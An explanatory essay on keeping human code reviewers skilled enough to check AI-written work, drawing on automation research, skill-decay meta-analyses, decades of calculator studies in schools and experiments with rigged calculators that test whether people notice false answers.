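# Keeping human overseers competent when AI does the routine work: evidence from calculators and later tools

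## What checking AI work demands of a person

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. In software, this is often done through code review, in which an engineer reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Reviewers used to spend much of the week writing similar code themselves, which taught them what mistakes look like. AI coding agents, programs that write code and run commands on a person's behalf, now write much of that code. The question of whether people can stay good at checking work they no longer do is older than AI. Teachers, doctors, pilots and reactor operators have all faced some version of it.

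### The parts of a check

Suppose an engineer at a payroll company asks an AI agent to add overtime pay. The company owes its staff one and a half times their normal rate for every hour beyond 40 in a week. The agent returns 400 changed lines in six files, and all the automated tests pass. The engineer now needs checking skill, the ability to tell whether work is right, which is different from the ability to produce it.

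A person checking a payroll program written by AI has to know the procedure, which is to pay the first 40 hours of the week at the normal rate and the rest at one and a half times that rate. Otherwise she cannot follow what the code does. She also needs to be able to estimate the answer. An employee who works 50 hours at $20 an hour should earn a little over $1,000 (the exact figure is $1,100). If the program prints $1,500, she can guess that it paid the higher rate for every hour.

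Estimation will miss some conceptual errors. Suppose the company pays every two weeks, and the agent's code counts overtime after 80 hours per pay period instead of 40 hours per week. An employee who works 50 hours one week and 30 the next then gets $1,600 instead of $1,700. The total looks reasonable, and a test with equal hours in both weeks would pass. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know that overtime is calculated weekly. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists this type of error, where the code is valid but its meaning is wrong, among the common failings of AI-written software.

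A reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong before knowing what it is. The agent has also edited a file that handles holiday pay, though nobody asked it to, and an experienced reviewer would stop there. Unfamiliar code makes such problems harder to notice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the code is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) cites evidence that developers can struggle to tell correct AI output from incorrect output while remaining confident in their judgement.

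Finally, the engineer must decide when to look closer, because she cannot trace all 400 lines by hand every time. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes the options she has at each point: evaluate the code, rely on it, reject it, have the agent regenerate it or repair it herself. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without a close look. The researchers relied on self-reports and recruited participants through social media and a paid panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

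### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the engineer approves the fortnight error. Her manager sees that she missed a bug, which could have happened for any of three reasons. She may have lost the ability to catch it through lack of practice, which is skill loss. She may never have developed that ability because an AI handled such logic for her while she learned to program, which is unformed skill. Or she may have been able to see the error but accepted the tool's output anyway, which is deference, also called automation bias by researchers. Refresher practice could help with skill loss, but it would do little for someone who defers.

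A manager can tell them apart with seeded errors, known mistakes planted in otherwise verified work to test whether checkers find them. Suppose the manager plants errors in 20 of 100 changes, one in each. The reviewer flags 15 of the 20 faulty changes and 4 of the 80 sound ones. Her detection rate, the share of real errors she flags, is 75 percent. Her false-alarm rate, the share of correct items she flags, is 5 percent.

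A reviewer's detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, work through a hypothetical case in which an out-of-practice team detects 21.5 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the team tolerates a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, it detects 50.6 percent. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tests, measures skill by converting each rate to a position on a normal curve and subtracting the false-alarm position from the detection position. The difference is about 0.86 in both cases, so the team is more willing to flag errors but no more skilled at finding them.

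To test whether the reviewer defers to the AI, the manager gives her two comparable sets of code changes. One comes with everything she normally sees, including the AI's summary and its verdict that the code is fine. The other comes without the summary or verdict, to measure her unaided performance. If she catches the errors on her own but misses them when she sees the AI's verdict, she is deferring. If she misses them both times, she lacks the skill.

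Telling whether a reviewer has lost a skill or never had it requires evidence about her past, ideally an earlier score on the same kind of test. Without one, the speed of retraining may give a clue. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes early experiments in which psychologists taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and then relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. A reviewer who becomes competent within days of retraining probably once had the skill, but these experiments are weak evidence for that because they tested only a handful of people on simple motor tasks.

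Gan and Gan distinguish an expert who has not followed the current situation from one who defers and one whose competence has deteriorated. The reviewer therefore needs time to read the surrounding code before each test, or her score will partly reflect unfamiliarity with it.

### Why automation removes the practice it depends on

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of how people lose skills or never develop them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

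She began with the tasks designers leave to people. Designers automate what they can specify, and the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill, but the automation has removed the occasions for practice. Manual control gets clumsier without use. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall, because how efficiently people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore now be inexperienced. When a plant needs manual control, something has usually gone wrong with it already, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

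The next generation of operators is worse off. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, and that people taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will neither understand nor remember much of it. Former manual operators watched over the automated plants of her day, and she warned that those plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have.

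Even a skilled person faces a further difficulty in checking. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. An engineer reviewing 400 lines of unfamiliar code with passing tests is in much the same position.

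Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Gan and Gan quantified a similar idea with an economic model in which an organisation chooses how much human practice to pay for. With a modest automated checker, the organisation detects 86.8 percent of errors in normal operation and 75.0 percent when the checker first fails. With an excellent one, it detects 99.3 percent in normal operation, stops paying for routine practice, and detects only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't describe any real workplace. They depend heavily on the assumption that human skill and the automated checker act largely as substitutes. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and for those the result could weaken or reverse.

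Code review also differs from the control-room work Bainbridge described. An engineer can usually leave a doubtful change unmerged until the next day, whereas the operator of a failing plant may have only seconds to act. The engineer also reads code all day, while the operator watches instruments that show little change. Bainbridge's conclusion is much weaker for software than for process plants if reading code is enough practice to maintain checking skill, but it applies almost unchanged if that skill depends on having recently written code.

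### Which skills fade fastest

Studies usually report skill loss as an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If practising reviewers average 70 points on a test, reviewers who stopped a year ago average 60, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is (70 − 60) ÷ 20, or 0.5. The same calculation works for one group tested before and after a break, with a minus sign for a decline.

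Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 such results from 53 articles that tested people before and after a period without practice. According to Tatel, they found an average loss of 0.01 standard deviations within a day and 1.40 after more than a year. On the test above, a loss of 1.40 standard deviations would lower a reviewer's score from 70 points to 42.

People's skills declined more on cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving and decision-making (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75). They also declined far more where researchers scored accuracy (−1.02) than where they scored speed (−0.33). Both comparisons are discouraging for code review, which is cognitive work whose value lies in accuracy. A reviewer whose skill faded in this pattern would miss more errors but keep most of her speed, which is the part her manager can see.

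These numbers are uncertain. Half of the results came from breaks of a week or less, and only 2 percent from breaks of more than a year, so the figure of 1.40 rests on about four data points. Some of the cognitive tasks were laboratory exercises like memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel also describes a later analysis by Wang and colleagues (2013), who included only tasks relevant to organisations. They found a loss of 0.71 after three to six months, and a smaller loss on tasks with many distinct steps (−0.26) than on tasks with few (−0.50). Reviewing a large program has many steps, so people may retain that skill better.

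*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger analysis and the journal version of Tatel's own, supports the finding on accuracy. It draws on 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and covers only skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube. People who rarely used their training lost half of what they had gained after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and about 13 months when measured by speed. These figures don't apply directly to code review, which has almost no motor component and which reviewers never entirely stop doing.

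### Why the question matters now

Some engineers already spend most of their time checking AI work. At Anthropic, Claude's developer, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, as Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. The filing doesn't define "contribution" and gives no figure for how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

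Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. One employee had written no code for about five months. The company expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code matches theirs in quality, and it warned that human review would become the bottleneck if reviewers could not keep pace. The Next Web, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), reported that review had already become the bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. It may well catch bugs that people miss, but it also gives human reviewers another judgment they could defer to.

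Evidence on whether expertise still helps is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew the subject well, but on coding tasks, people from other major occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. A session counted as successful if it accomplished the goal and there was evidence such as passing tests or committed work. The payroll change with the fortnight error could have met that standard.

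People who worry about this trend often compare it to the use of calculators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article that restates much of Bainbridge's argument and applies it to AI, asserts that calculators took a generation to dull mental arithmetic, but it offers no study to support this. Calculators are nonetheless the best-studied precedent, because researchers have spent some fifty years comparing pupils who learned with them and pupils who learned without them, often taking the calculators away for the test. Arithmetic also has answers that anyone can verify, so researchers could measure unaided performance more exactly than most workplaces allow.

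## Arithmetic skill after calculators entered schools

### How the experiments worked

In a typical calculator experiment, some school classes use calculators in their mathematics lessons for a few weeks while others cover the same topics with pencil and paper, and then all of them take the same test. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a review of 34 studies, describes this as the usual design, most often with a test before the lessons as well. *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, one such experiment, involved 175 American sixth-graders, who are usually 11 or 12, in six existing classes at two schools. At each school, two classes learned decimals and metric units with calculators and one with pencil and paper, for 30 to 50 minutes a day.

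Researchers comparing classes taught with and without calculators have to decide whether the calculator classes may use them in the test. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, pooled 79 research reports on calculators, and Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, updated that work with 53 studies, nearly all of them later. Ellington kept two of Hembree's terms. A "maintenance" effect is the difference between the groups when nobody may use a calculator in the test. An "extension" effect is the difference when only the calculator group may use one. The maintenance tests usually came straight after the lessons, so "maintenance" here does not mean keeping a skill over time. Ellington's word for what pupils could still do some weeks later is "retention".

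The maintenance effect is the relevant one for checking AI work, because it measures how well pupils perform without a calculator. An extension effect compares pupils using a calculator with pupils working without one.

A single pair of classes can't settle much. Ellington estimated the variance of each effect size g, meaning how far it might stray by chance, with this formula:

(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + g² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))

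n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pupils in the two groups. For two classes of 25 with equal averages, the variance is 0.08. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.28, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.55 on either side of zero. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, the two classes would have to differ by about 11 points for us to be confident that the difference wasn't due to chance. A meta-analysis reduces this uncertainty by averaging many effect sizes. It weights each one by 1 divided by its variance, so larger studies count more.

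### Results with and without the calculator

Hembree published his findings with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986, and Ellington published an analysis of 54 studies in 2003. In *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, an evidence review for English schools, Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018) compared the two articles and gave more weight to the later one. The table shows their figures, with the number of pooled results in brackets where the review gives it. A positive number means that the pupils who learned with calculators did better.

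| Skill | Calculators in the test? | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | No | 0.137 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Computation, Grade 4 only | No | −0.152 (7) | – |
| Computation, low attainers only | No | −0.107 (13), not significant | – |
| Concepts | No | – | −0.05 |
| Operations overall | No | – | 0.17 |
| Computation | Yes | 0.636 (29) | 0.41 |
| Concepts | Yes | – | 0.44 |
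| Operations overall | Yes | 0.737, results varied widely | 0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | No in the 1986 figure | 0.203 (33) | 0.22 (12) |
| Attitude to mathematics | Not applicable | 0.190 (56) | 0.20 (12) |

"Operations" covers the skills that a set problem directly requires, including calculation and understanding of concepts. "Problem solving" means that pupils had to choose the method themselves.

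When everyone worked on paper, pupils who had learned with calculators did about as well as pupils who had not. On a test with a standard deviation of 20, the 1986 figure for computation equals an advantage of about 3 points for pupils who had learned with calculators, and the 2003 figure equals a disadvantage of less than half a point. The 2003 figure of 0.17 for operations overall is higher than the figures for both computation and concepts, so it can't be their average and must be based on different results. It is weak evidence that calculators improved written arithmetic.

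When calculators were allowed in the test, the calculator group led on computation by 0.41 in one analysis and 0.636 in the other, or about 8 and 13 points. That lead almost disappeared when pupils were tested without calculators. Someone who saw only their calculator-aided work would have concluded that they had become much better at arithmetic, and a manager who sees only a team's AI-aided work could overestimate the team's skill in the same way.

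### The Grade 4 exception

American pupils in Grade 4 (aged nine or ten) who learned with calculators scored 0.152 standard deviations lower on paper-and-pencil tests, or about 3 points. Hembree concluded that sustained calculator use at that age appeared to damage basic skills. Many American schools teach multiplication and division of larger numbers at about this stage, so calculators may have displaced practice just when pupils needed it. If so, the skill was unformed rather than lost, because these children did not yet have a settled method.

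The result is less secure than it looks, though, partly because it rests on seven effect sizes. Hembree's studies also mainly covered seven grades, third to ninth. Even if calculators had made no difference in any of them, there would have been about a 30 percent chance of a significant effect in at least one grade. Ellington also describes a later meta-analysis by Brian Smith, who pooled 24 studies from 1984 to 1995 and found no significant effect on achievement in Grades 4 to 6. Smith missed several relevant studies, and Hodgen and colleagues found that most of those he included also appear in Ellington's 2003 article, so his analysis adds little independent evidence.

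Ellington could not retest the finding with the 53 studies in the dissertation. Nearly 70 percent of them involved at least one of Grades 8 to 12. Kindergarten and first grade each appeared in one study, and second grade appeared in none. For mixed-ability classes up to Grade 5, the effect on operations without calculators was 0.07 and not significant. Ellington did not report Grade 4 separately.

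### Stronger and weaker pupils

The 2000 dissertation gives a more detailed breakdown than the 2003 figures in the table, and the breakdown is less reassuring than the averages. Its 37 results on computation without calculators ran from −1.33 to 1.61, a far wider spread than chance would produce, so Ellington grouped them by the pupils' ability.

Low-ability pupils who had learned with calculators scored 0.298 higher on paper than those who had not, with an interval from 0.078 to 0.518. In mixed classes the difference was 0.084 and not significant. High-ability pupils scored 0.307 lower on average, but the ten results for this group varied so much, from −1.33 to 0.54, that Ellington drew no statistical inference from the average.

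Graphing calculators, which can plot functions as well as calculate, also had a negative effect on computation without them. The four results averaged −0.267, with an interval from −0.521 to −0.013. At least two of the four are also among the ten results for high-ability pupils, so the two findings rest partly on the same data. Two more studies with null results would have made the graphing-calculator effect insignificant.

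Ellington nevertheless concluded that pupils of all abilities maintained their paper-and-pencil skills with all types of calculator. Most of the data support this conclusion, but it is too confident about able pupils. They may have had the most to lose, because they would otherwise have practised written methods until they were fluent. The dissertation does not test this explanation. The two studies' findings also differ on weaker pupils, whom Hembree and Dessart found slightly, but not significantly, worse off with calculators.

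### What the averages leave open

In most of these experiments, calculators supplemented ordinary teaching. Hembree limited his conclusion to calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction", and Ellington did the same. According to Ellington, pupils in Hembree's studies mostly used calculators for computation, drill and checking work done on paper. In two-thirds of the later studies, calculators played a larger part in the teaching. In either case, pupils in the calculator classes could still learn and practise written methods.

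The experiments therefore tested whether adding a calculator does harm while students keep practicing, not what happens when practice stops. An engineer who has written no code for five months has stopped practicing, unlike a child who has a calculator but still does long division every week.

Many of the experiments were also short. In Ellington's collection, the period of calculator use ranged from zero to 650 school days (about three and a half school years), and in roughly 40 percent of the studies it lasted 30 days or less. Seven studies gave pupils no calculator lessons before the test. A few weeks of calculator use was unlikely to erase skills that a child had practised for years.

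Another difficulty is that the comparison pupils could use calculators outside school. A basic calculator cost nearly $50 in 1974, but prices fell so fast that within a few years, Ellington writes, virtually every home had one. In *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, an experiment with sixth-graders, ten pupils in the pencil-and-paper group admitted using calculators at home. Excluding them did not change the result, which favoured the calculator group, but other pupils may have used calculators without reporting it. Unreported use makes the two groups more alike, which shrinks any difference between their results, whichever group it favours.

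The published intervals are probably also too narrow. Ellington's variance formula treats pupils as if each had joined a group separately, but the studies used whole classes. Pupils in one class share a teacher, a timetable and classmates. In the experiment with 175 sixth-graders, only two classes used pencil and paper, so one unusually good teacher could have raised the average of the whole comparison group.

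Above all, the subjects were children who were still learning. Their results provide some evidence about whether a tool stops people from acquiring a skill, but very little about whether competent adults lose a skill once they hand the work over. Most engineers who review AI-written code today are in the second situation.

### Retention after a delay

Retention is the closest these studies come to measuring skill loss, but only three of Ellington's 53 studies retested pupils after a set delay, which ranged from two to twelve weeks. Their four effect sizes for operations without calculators were −0.230, −0.145, −0.138 and −0.097. The weighted average was −0.138, with a 95 percent interval from −0.390 to 0.114.

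On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, the calculator pupils scored about 3 points lower, with an interval from 8 points lower to 2 points higher. A large loss, of half a standard deviation or more, is therefore unlikely over these delays, and so is a sizeable benefit. The interval is consistent with no effect, but also with a loss of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be larger than any of the no-calculator effects in the table of results.

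The data did not show a difference between the two groups' delayed scores, but they came from too few pupils to show a modest one. Ellington's statement that the scores were no different is therefore too firm. By the variance formula, an interval this wide corresponds to about 240 pupils in two equal groups. Researchers would have needed about 800 pupils for the interval around an observed difference of 0.138 to exclude zero, and about 1,600 to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

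All four results were negative, which is only suggestive. If calculators made no difference and the results were independent, all four would fall on the same side of zero one time in eight. The results were also not fully independent, because they came from only three studies.

Pupils who kept their calculators for the delayed test did better on average, by 0.388, but the five results ranged from −0.40 to 1.32, and Ellington could not find out why they varied. Hodgen and colleagues note that too few of the studies in the 2003 article examined retention, or the use of skills in other subjects, to support any conclusion. Even a good set of studies with delays of up to twelve weeks would not show what happens over a year.

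### Estimation

Estimation is probably the part of arithmetic that matters most for checking, but the calculator experiments provide almost no data on it. Ellington planned to analyse it, but none of the 53 studies had reported any data. Hembree had found some data, which showed a positive effect that was not statistically significant.

The other evidence is mainly impressions. A 1981 review by Rabe, which Ellington summarises, reported teachers' observations that pupils with calculators were more likely to ask whether an answer was reasonable before moving on. The teachers knew which pupils had calculators, and such observations can't replace a test.

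*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites less encouraging research, in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating and tended not to examine the result afterwards. These findings concern habit more than ability, since a student who can estimate well may not bother to, and a test of estimation would not reveal that. The findings also do not show whether calculators weakened the habit, because they include no comparable students who grew up without calculators.

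Most researchers tested whether calculators harmed written arithmetic, the question parents and teachers were arguing about. They could easily have tested estimation too, by giving a page of sums to the two groups of pupils they already had and asking for a rough answer to each sum within a few seconds.

### American scores over several decades

Experiments that last weeks can't show what happens when a whole society stops calculating on paper. National tests cover longer periods but have no comparison group.

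The longest American record comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. Its main test changes with the curriculum, while its long-term trend test keeps the same instruments and puts more emphasis on computation. For these reasons, ASCD's *The Arithmetic Gap* treats the trend test as the better record of change. Pupils may not use calculators in the trend test, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *The Nation's Report Card*, so it measures unaided performance.

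Johnny Lott, president of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics from 2002 to 2004, summarised the trend results from 1973 to 1996. Nine-year-olds and 13-year-olds improved over the period, while 17-year-olds declined until 1982 and then generally improved. Lott's organisation had promoted calculators for decades, but his summary is simple and readers can check it against the public scores.

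The timing is evidence against blaming calculators for the fall in 17-year-olds' scores. Ellington cites a 1982 report that fewer than 20 percent of elementary teachers and fewer than 36 percent of high school teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons. The scores therefore fell while most teachers still didn't allow calculators, and recovered as more teachers did. Teenagers could have used calculators at home in the 1970s, so the timing doesn't completely rule them out as a cause. A rising total score could also hide a fall in computation if pupils improved at other skills.

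Tom Loveless, then an education researcher at the Brookings Institution, looked for a fall in arithmetic skill. In Brookings' *Trends in Math*, he and his colleagues sorted the trend test's computation questions into ten areas and compared the share of correct answers in 1982, 1990 and 1999. On the four addition questions, the share rose from 71.4 percent in 1982 to 75.7 percent in 1990 and was 75.5 percent in 1999. Loveless found worse results elsewhere, particularly among 17-year-olds, whose performance on some arithmetic questions declined in the 1990s.

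He called these findings "merely suggestive" because each area had only a few questions. NAEP staff objected that he had left out relevant questions and would have found stronger performance if he had included percentages. The national data on plain arithmetic were so limited that a handful of questions determined whether American teenagers seemed to be getting worse at it.

Even if Loveless was right about the decline, calculators were not the only change in schools. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended that teachers spend less time on paper-and-pencil computation and that pupils have calculators for solving problems. Loveless (2004) recounts in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* that by 2000 all but two states had modelled their standards on the council's, and publishers had rewritten their textbooks to match. Calculators and reduced practice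 thus reached classrooms together, and pupils who spend less time on long division will get worse at it even without calculators.

The distinction matters less for this comparison than it did to the parents and mathematicians who fought over it. Schools cut back written practice partly because a machine could do the work, and a software company may let its engineers stop writing code for the same reason. If reduced practice caused the decline, keeping up the practice might have prevented it even with calculators in every classroom. That explanation is more hopeful than one in which calculators themselves caused the decline, and it fits the experiments, in which students kept practicing and mostly kept their skills.

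A later fall in mathematics scores among 13-year-olds is even harder to connect with calculators, which were an old technology by then. Scores had risen comparatively fast for about three decades before falling, and Loveless told the LA School Report that he did not think anyone had been able to identify the cause.

### Long division in the Netherlands

Dutch national tests show a clearer decline in a written skill. In *Solution strategies and achievement in Dutch complex arithmetic*, Marian Hickendorff and colleagues (2009) used pupils' written work to study how those at the end of primary school, aged about 12, tried to solve harder division problems in 1997 and in 2004. Performance dropped sharply between the two years.

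Fewer pupils in 2004 used traditional long division, and more of them, especially boys, gave an answer without writing anything down, which was less accurate. That shift accounts for part of the decline. The rest came from lower accuracy within each of the main methods, including long division.

Changes in teaching are again the obvious alternative explanation. Dutch schools had been moving to realistic mathematics education, which gave more room to informal methods and mental strategies and less to the standard written procedures. Pupils who had spent less time on long division would probably use it less often and less well. The national tests include no pupils who had the new teaching but no access to calculators, so they cannot separate the two causes.

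The change in working habits is still worth noticing. When pupils write down only the answer, they and their teachers have no steps to check if it looks wrong.

### Adults' arithmetic

Jamie Campbell and Qilin Xue's *Cognitive Arithmetic Across Cultures* (2001) compared three groups of university students: Chinese students educated in Asia, Canadians of Chinese origin, and Canadians of non-Asian origin. The students all solved simple problems such as 3 × 4 and then took a test of longer calculations.

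On the longer calculations, the students educated in Asia beat both Canadian groups. Heavier calculator use in Canadian schools could explain this, but so could fewer hours of practice, different textbooks or lower expectations. The students who had come from Asia to study may also have been an unusually able group.

The results on simple problems suggest that calculators don't explain the difference in skill. Chinese Canadians did as well on these problems as the students educated in Asia, and better than other Canadians. Both Canadian groups had gone through Canadian schooling, so what schools allowed in lessons can't easily explain the gap between them. Campbell and Xue attributed it to influences outside school. Practice at home, for example, could have made up for any practice the schools had dropped.

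LaCour and colleagues write that the mathematical abilities of American college students appear to be declining, but that an experiment to test whether calculators are the cause would be prohibitive or impossible, because nearly everybody uses them. Another possible cause is that a larger share of young people now goes to college, which would lower the average even if no individual's skill had changed.

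Studies that link heavy calculator use with low scores are also hard to interpret because weak arithmetic may lead people to use calculators in the first place. LaCour and colleagues tested this with 240 undergraduates who had an on-screen calculator, and found that students with weaker number skills were no more likely to use it than others. But nearly all the students used it for at least some problems, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Hodgen and colleagues report that the direction of the link among schoolchildren varies with pupils' age and how often they use calculators, so a simple correlation proves very little.

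The World Economic Forum's claim that calculators dulled mental arithmetic may therefore be true, but none of this evidence establishes it. The best-supported finding is that children who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching were, on average, about as good at written arithmetic as children who did not use them. Nobody ran the experiment that would be most informative about AI, in which competent adults stop doing a task for a year and then judge someone else's work.

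### Which skills declined, held or went unmeasured

In the table, "held" means that calculator users did no worse than comparable pupils when both worked without calculators. It does not mean that either group matched pupils of an earlier generation.

| Skill | Outcome | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written long division, Dutch 12-year-olds | Declined | Lower accuracy in 2004 than in 1997 (Hickendorff and colleagues) | Schools changed how they taught division |
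| Some written arithmetic, American 17-year-olds | Probably declined in the 1990s | Selected trend-test questions (Brookings) | Few questions, a disputed selection and less teaching of computation |
| Written computation, Grade 4 | Lower with calculators | −0.152 (Hembree and Dessart) | Seven results, and one grade among several |
| Written computation, most pupils | Held | 0.137 (Hembree and Dessart) and −0.02 (Ellington's 2003 article) | Ordinary teaching and practice continued |
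| Understanding of concepts | Held | −0.05 (Ellington's 2003 article) | Tests usually came straight after the lessons |
| Problem solving on paper | Held or improved slightly | 0.203 (Hembree and Dessart) | Effects varied between grades |
| Written computation, high-ability pupils | Unclear, possibly lower | −0.307 (Ellington's 2000 dissertation) | Ten results that disagreed widely |
| Written skills after a delay | Not properly measured | −0.138, interval −0.390 to 0.114 (Ellington's 2000 dissertation) | Four results, with delays of twelve weeks at most |
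| Estimation | Not properly measured | No data in 53 studies (Ellington's 2000 dissertation) | Hembree's earlier positive result was not significant |
| Adults' arithmetic after years of calculator use | Not properly measured | Comparisons between groups of students (Campbell and Xue) | Schooling and home practice differed too |

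## Whether people notice when a calculator is wrong

The classroom experiments produced almost no data on estimation, but a few researchers tested directly whether people check a calculator's answers. They gave people a calculator that displayed false answers, and then recorded whether anyone noticed. The false answers work like seeded errors, because the researchers know which ones are wrong.

### Good estimators who doubted themselves

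In an early experiment reported in 1980, Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt wired a calculator to give incorrect answers, then told students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates on it. Craghead (1991) recounts in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* that these people usually accepted the false answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong.

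Lack of skill can't easily explain why people deferred to the calculator. For a 1982 article, Reys and colleagues gave a 55-question estimation test to more than 1,200 pupils in Grades 7 to 12 and some adults, and picked out 59 good estimators. These were probably the same people who used the rigged calculator. They had already made an estimate and could see that the display didn't match it, yet they accepted the displayed answer.

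How unreasonable that was depends on how far the display was from the estimate, which Craghead's summary does not give. A difference of 10 percent probably just means the estimate is rough, but a good estimator should suspect a display that is double the estimate.

Glasgow and Reys used the method with college students in *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* (1998). LaCour and colleagues cite it among earlier experiments on how much highly numerate people defer to a calculator.

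A survey suggests why people trust a calculator over their own work. McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013), in *What to Trust*, asked 111 American high school students taking advanced calculus to imagine that their graphing calculator gave a different answer from the one they had worked out by hand. Sixty of them (54 percent) said they would trust the calculator, 39 (35 percent) would trust their own work, and 12 did not choose. Of the 60 who trusted the calculator, 36 explained that it is easy to make careless mistakes by hand. Many of those who trusted their own work worried that they had pressed a wrong button.

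Teachers' ratings of the students' ability showed no detectable link to which answer they would trust, though 111 students are too few to rule out a modest one. The question was also hypothetical, so the students who said they would recheck both versions before deciding might not do so in practice. One very confident calculator user would have tried to change the written work until it matched the display.

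In both cases the person already knew that two answers conflicted. Someone who types a problem into a calculator without estimating first has no second answer to compare with the display, and can catch an error only by noticing that the answer itself looks wrong.

### A grandmother aged 60

LaCour and colleagues ran three studies, with 482 undergraduates in total, to test whether people notice when a calculator is wrong. In Study 1, the researchers told 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that they were helping to test a tutoring program. Each student answered six problems with an on-screen calculator and 28 numeracy questions without it. The calculator worked properly for half of the students. For the other 120, it added 15 percent to the answers on the third and fifth problems, rounded to a whole number.

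In the third problem, students had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. The answer is 52, but the rigged calculator showed 60. In the fifth, they had to find the price per credit hour if 12 credit hours cost $6,766. The answer is $563.83, but the calculator showed 648. Half of the students saw only the arithmetic, as "What is 1,994 minus 1,942?" and 6,766 divided by 12.

The researchers counted a student as suspicious of a false answer if the student overrode the calculator or rechecked it. A student overrode it by typing in the whole problem, seeing the false answer and submitting the right one instead, and rechecked it by typing the problem in at least twice. The calculator gave the same false answer every time. At the end, students could also report doubts about the calculator in a general feedback box.

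Of the 94 students who used the rigged calculator for the grandmother's age, 20 reacted (21 percent). Of the 109 who used it for the tuition problem, 8 did (7 percent). Only 4 of the 120 mentioned suspicion in the feedback box. Among the students whose calculator worked, 2 of 120 retyped the age problem and none retyped the tuition problem. The students who rechecked a false answer were therefore probably reacting to it rather than being careful in general.

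These counts of suspicious students only approximate detection rates. They include students who retyped the problem, saw the wrong answer of 60 again and submitted it, and they miss students who doubted the answer but submitted it without retyping anything.

The low numbers also don't prove that students failed to estimate, because a reasonable estimate can be too rough to reveal a 15 percent error. Someone who rounds 1994 to 2000 and 1942 to 1940 gets exactly 60. Someone who rounds 6,766 ÷ 12 to 7,000 ÷ 10 gets 700, which is closer to the false answer than to the true one. The payroll engineer, who expects a little over $1,000, would have the same difficulty if the program printed $1,265 instead of $1,100.

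Checking the last digit catches the false age without any estimation. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much*, an article from Australia's national science agency, points out that 1994 − 1942 has to end in 2, because 4 − 2 = 2, so the answer can't be a round number like 60. This check takes a second, but the person has to think of doing it.

### A grandmother aged 114

LaCour and colleagues wondered whether their errors had been too subtle. In pilot tests with 61 people, they tried adding 30, 60, 90 and 120 percent to the calculator's answers, and only 120 percent made suspicion much more common. They used that figure in Study 2, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, and in Study 3, with another 122 students there who could win a small prize. This time every student had a rigged calculator.

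They also added two problems on which the calculator gave an answer of the wrong kind. It showed −63 for −9 × −7, though the product of two negative numbers is positive, and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, though half of 0.9 can't be more than 0.9.

The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator on each problem reacted to the false answer.

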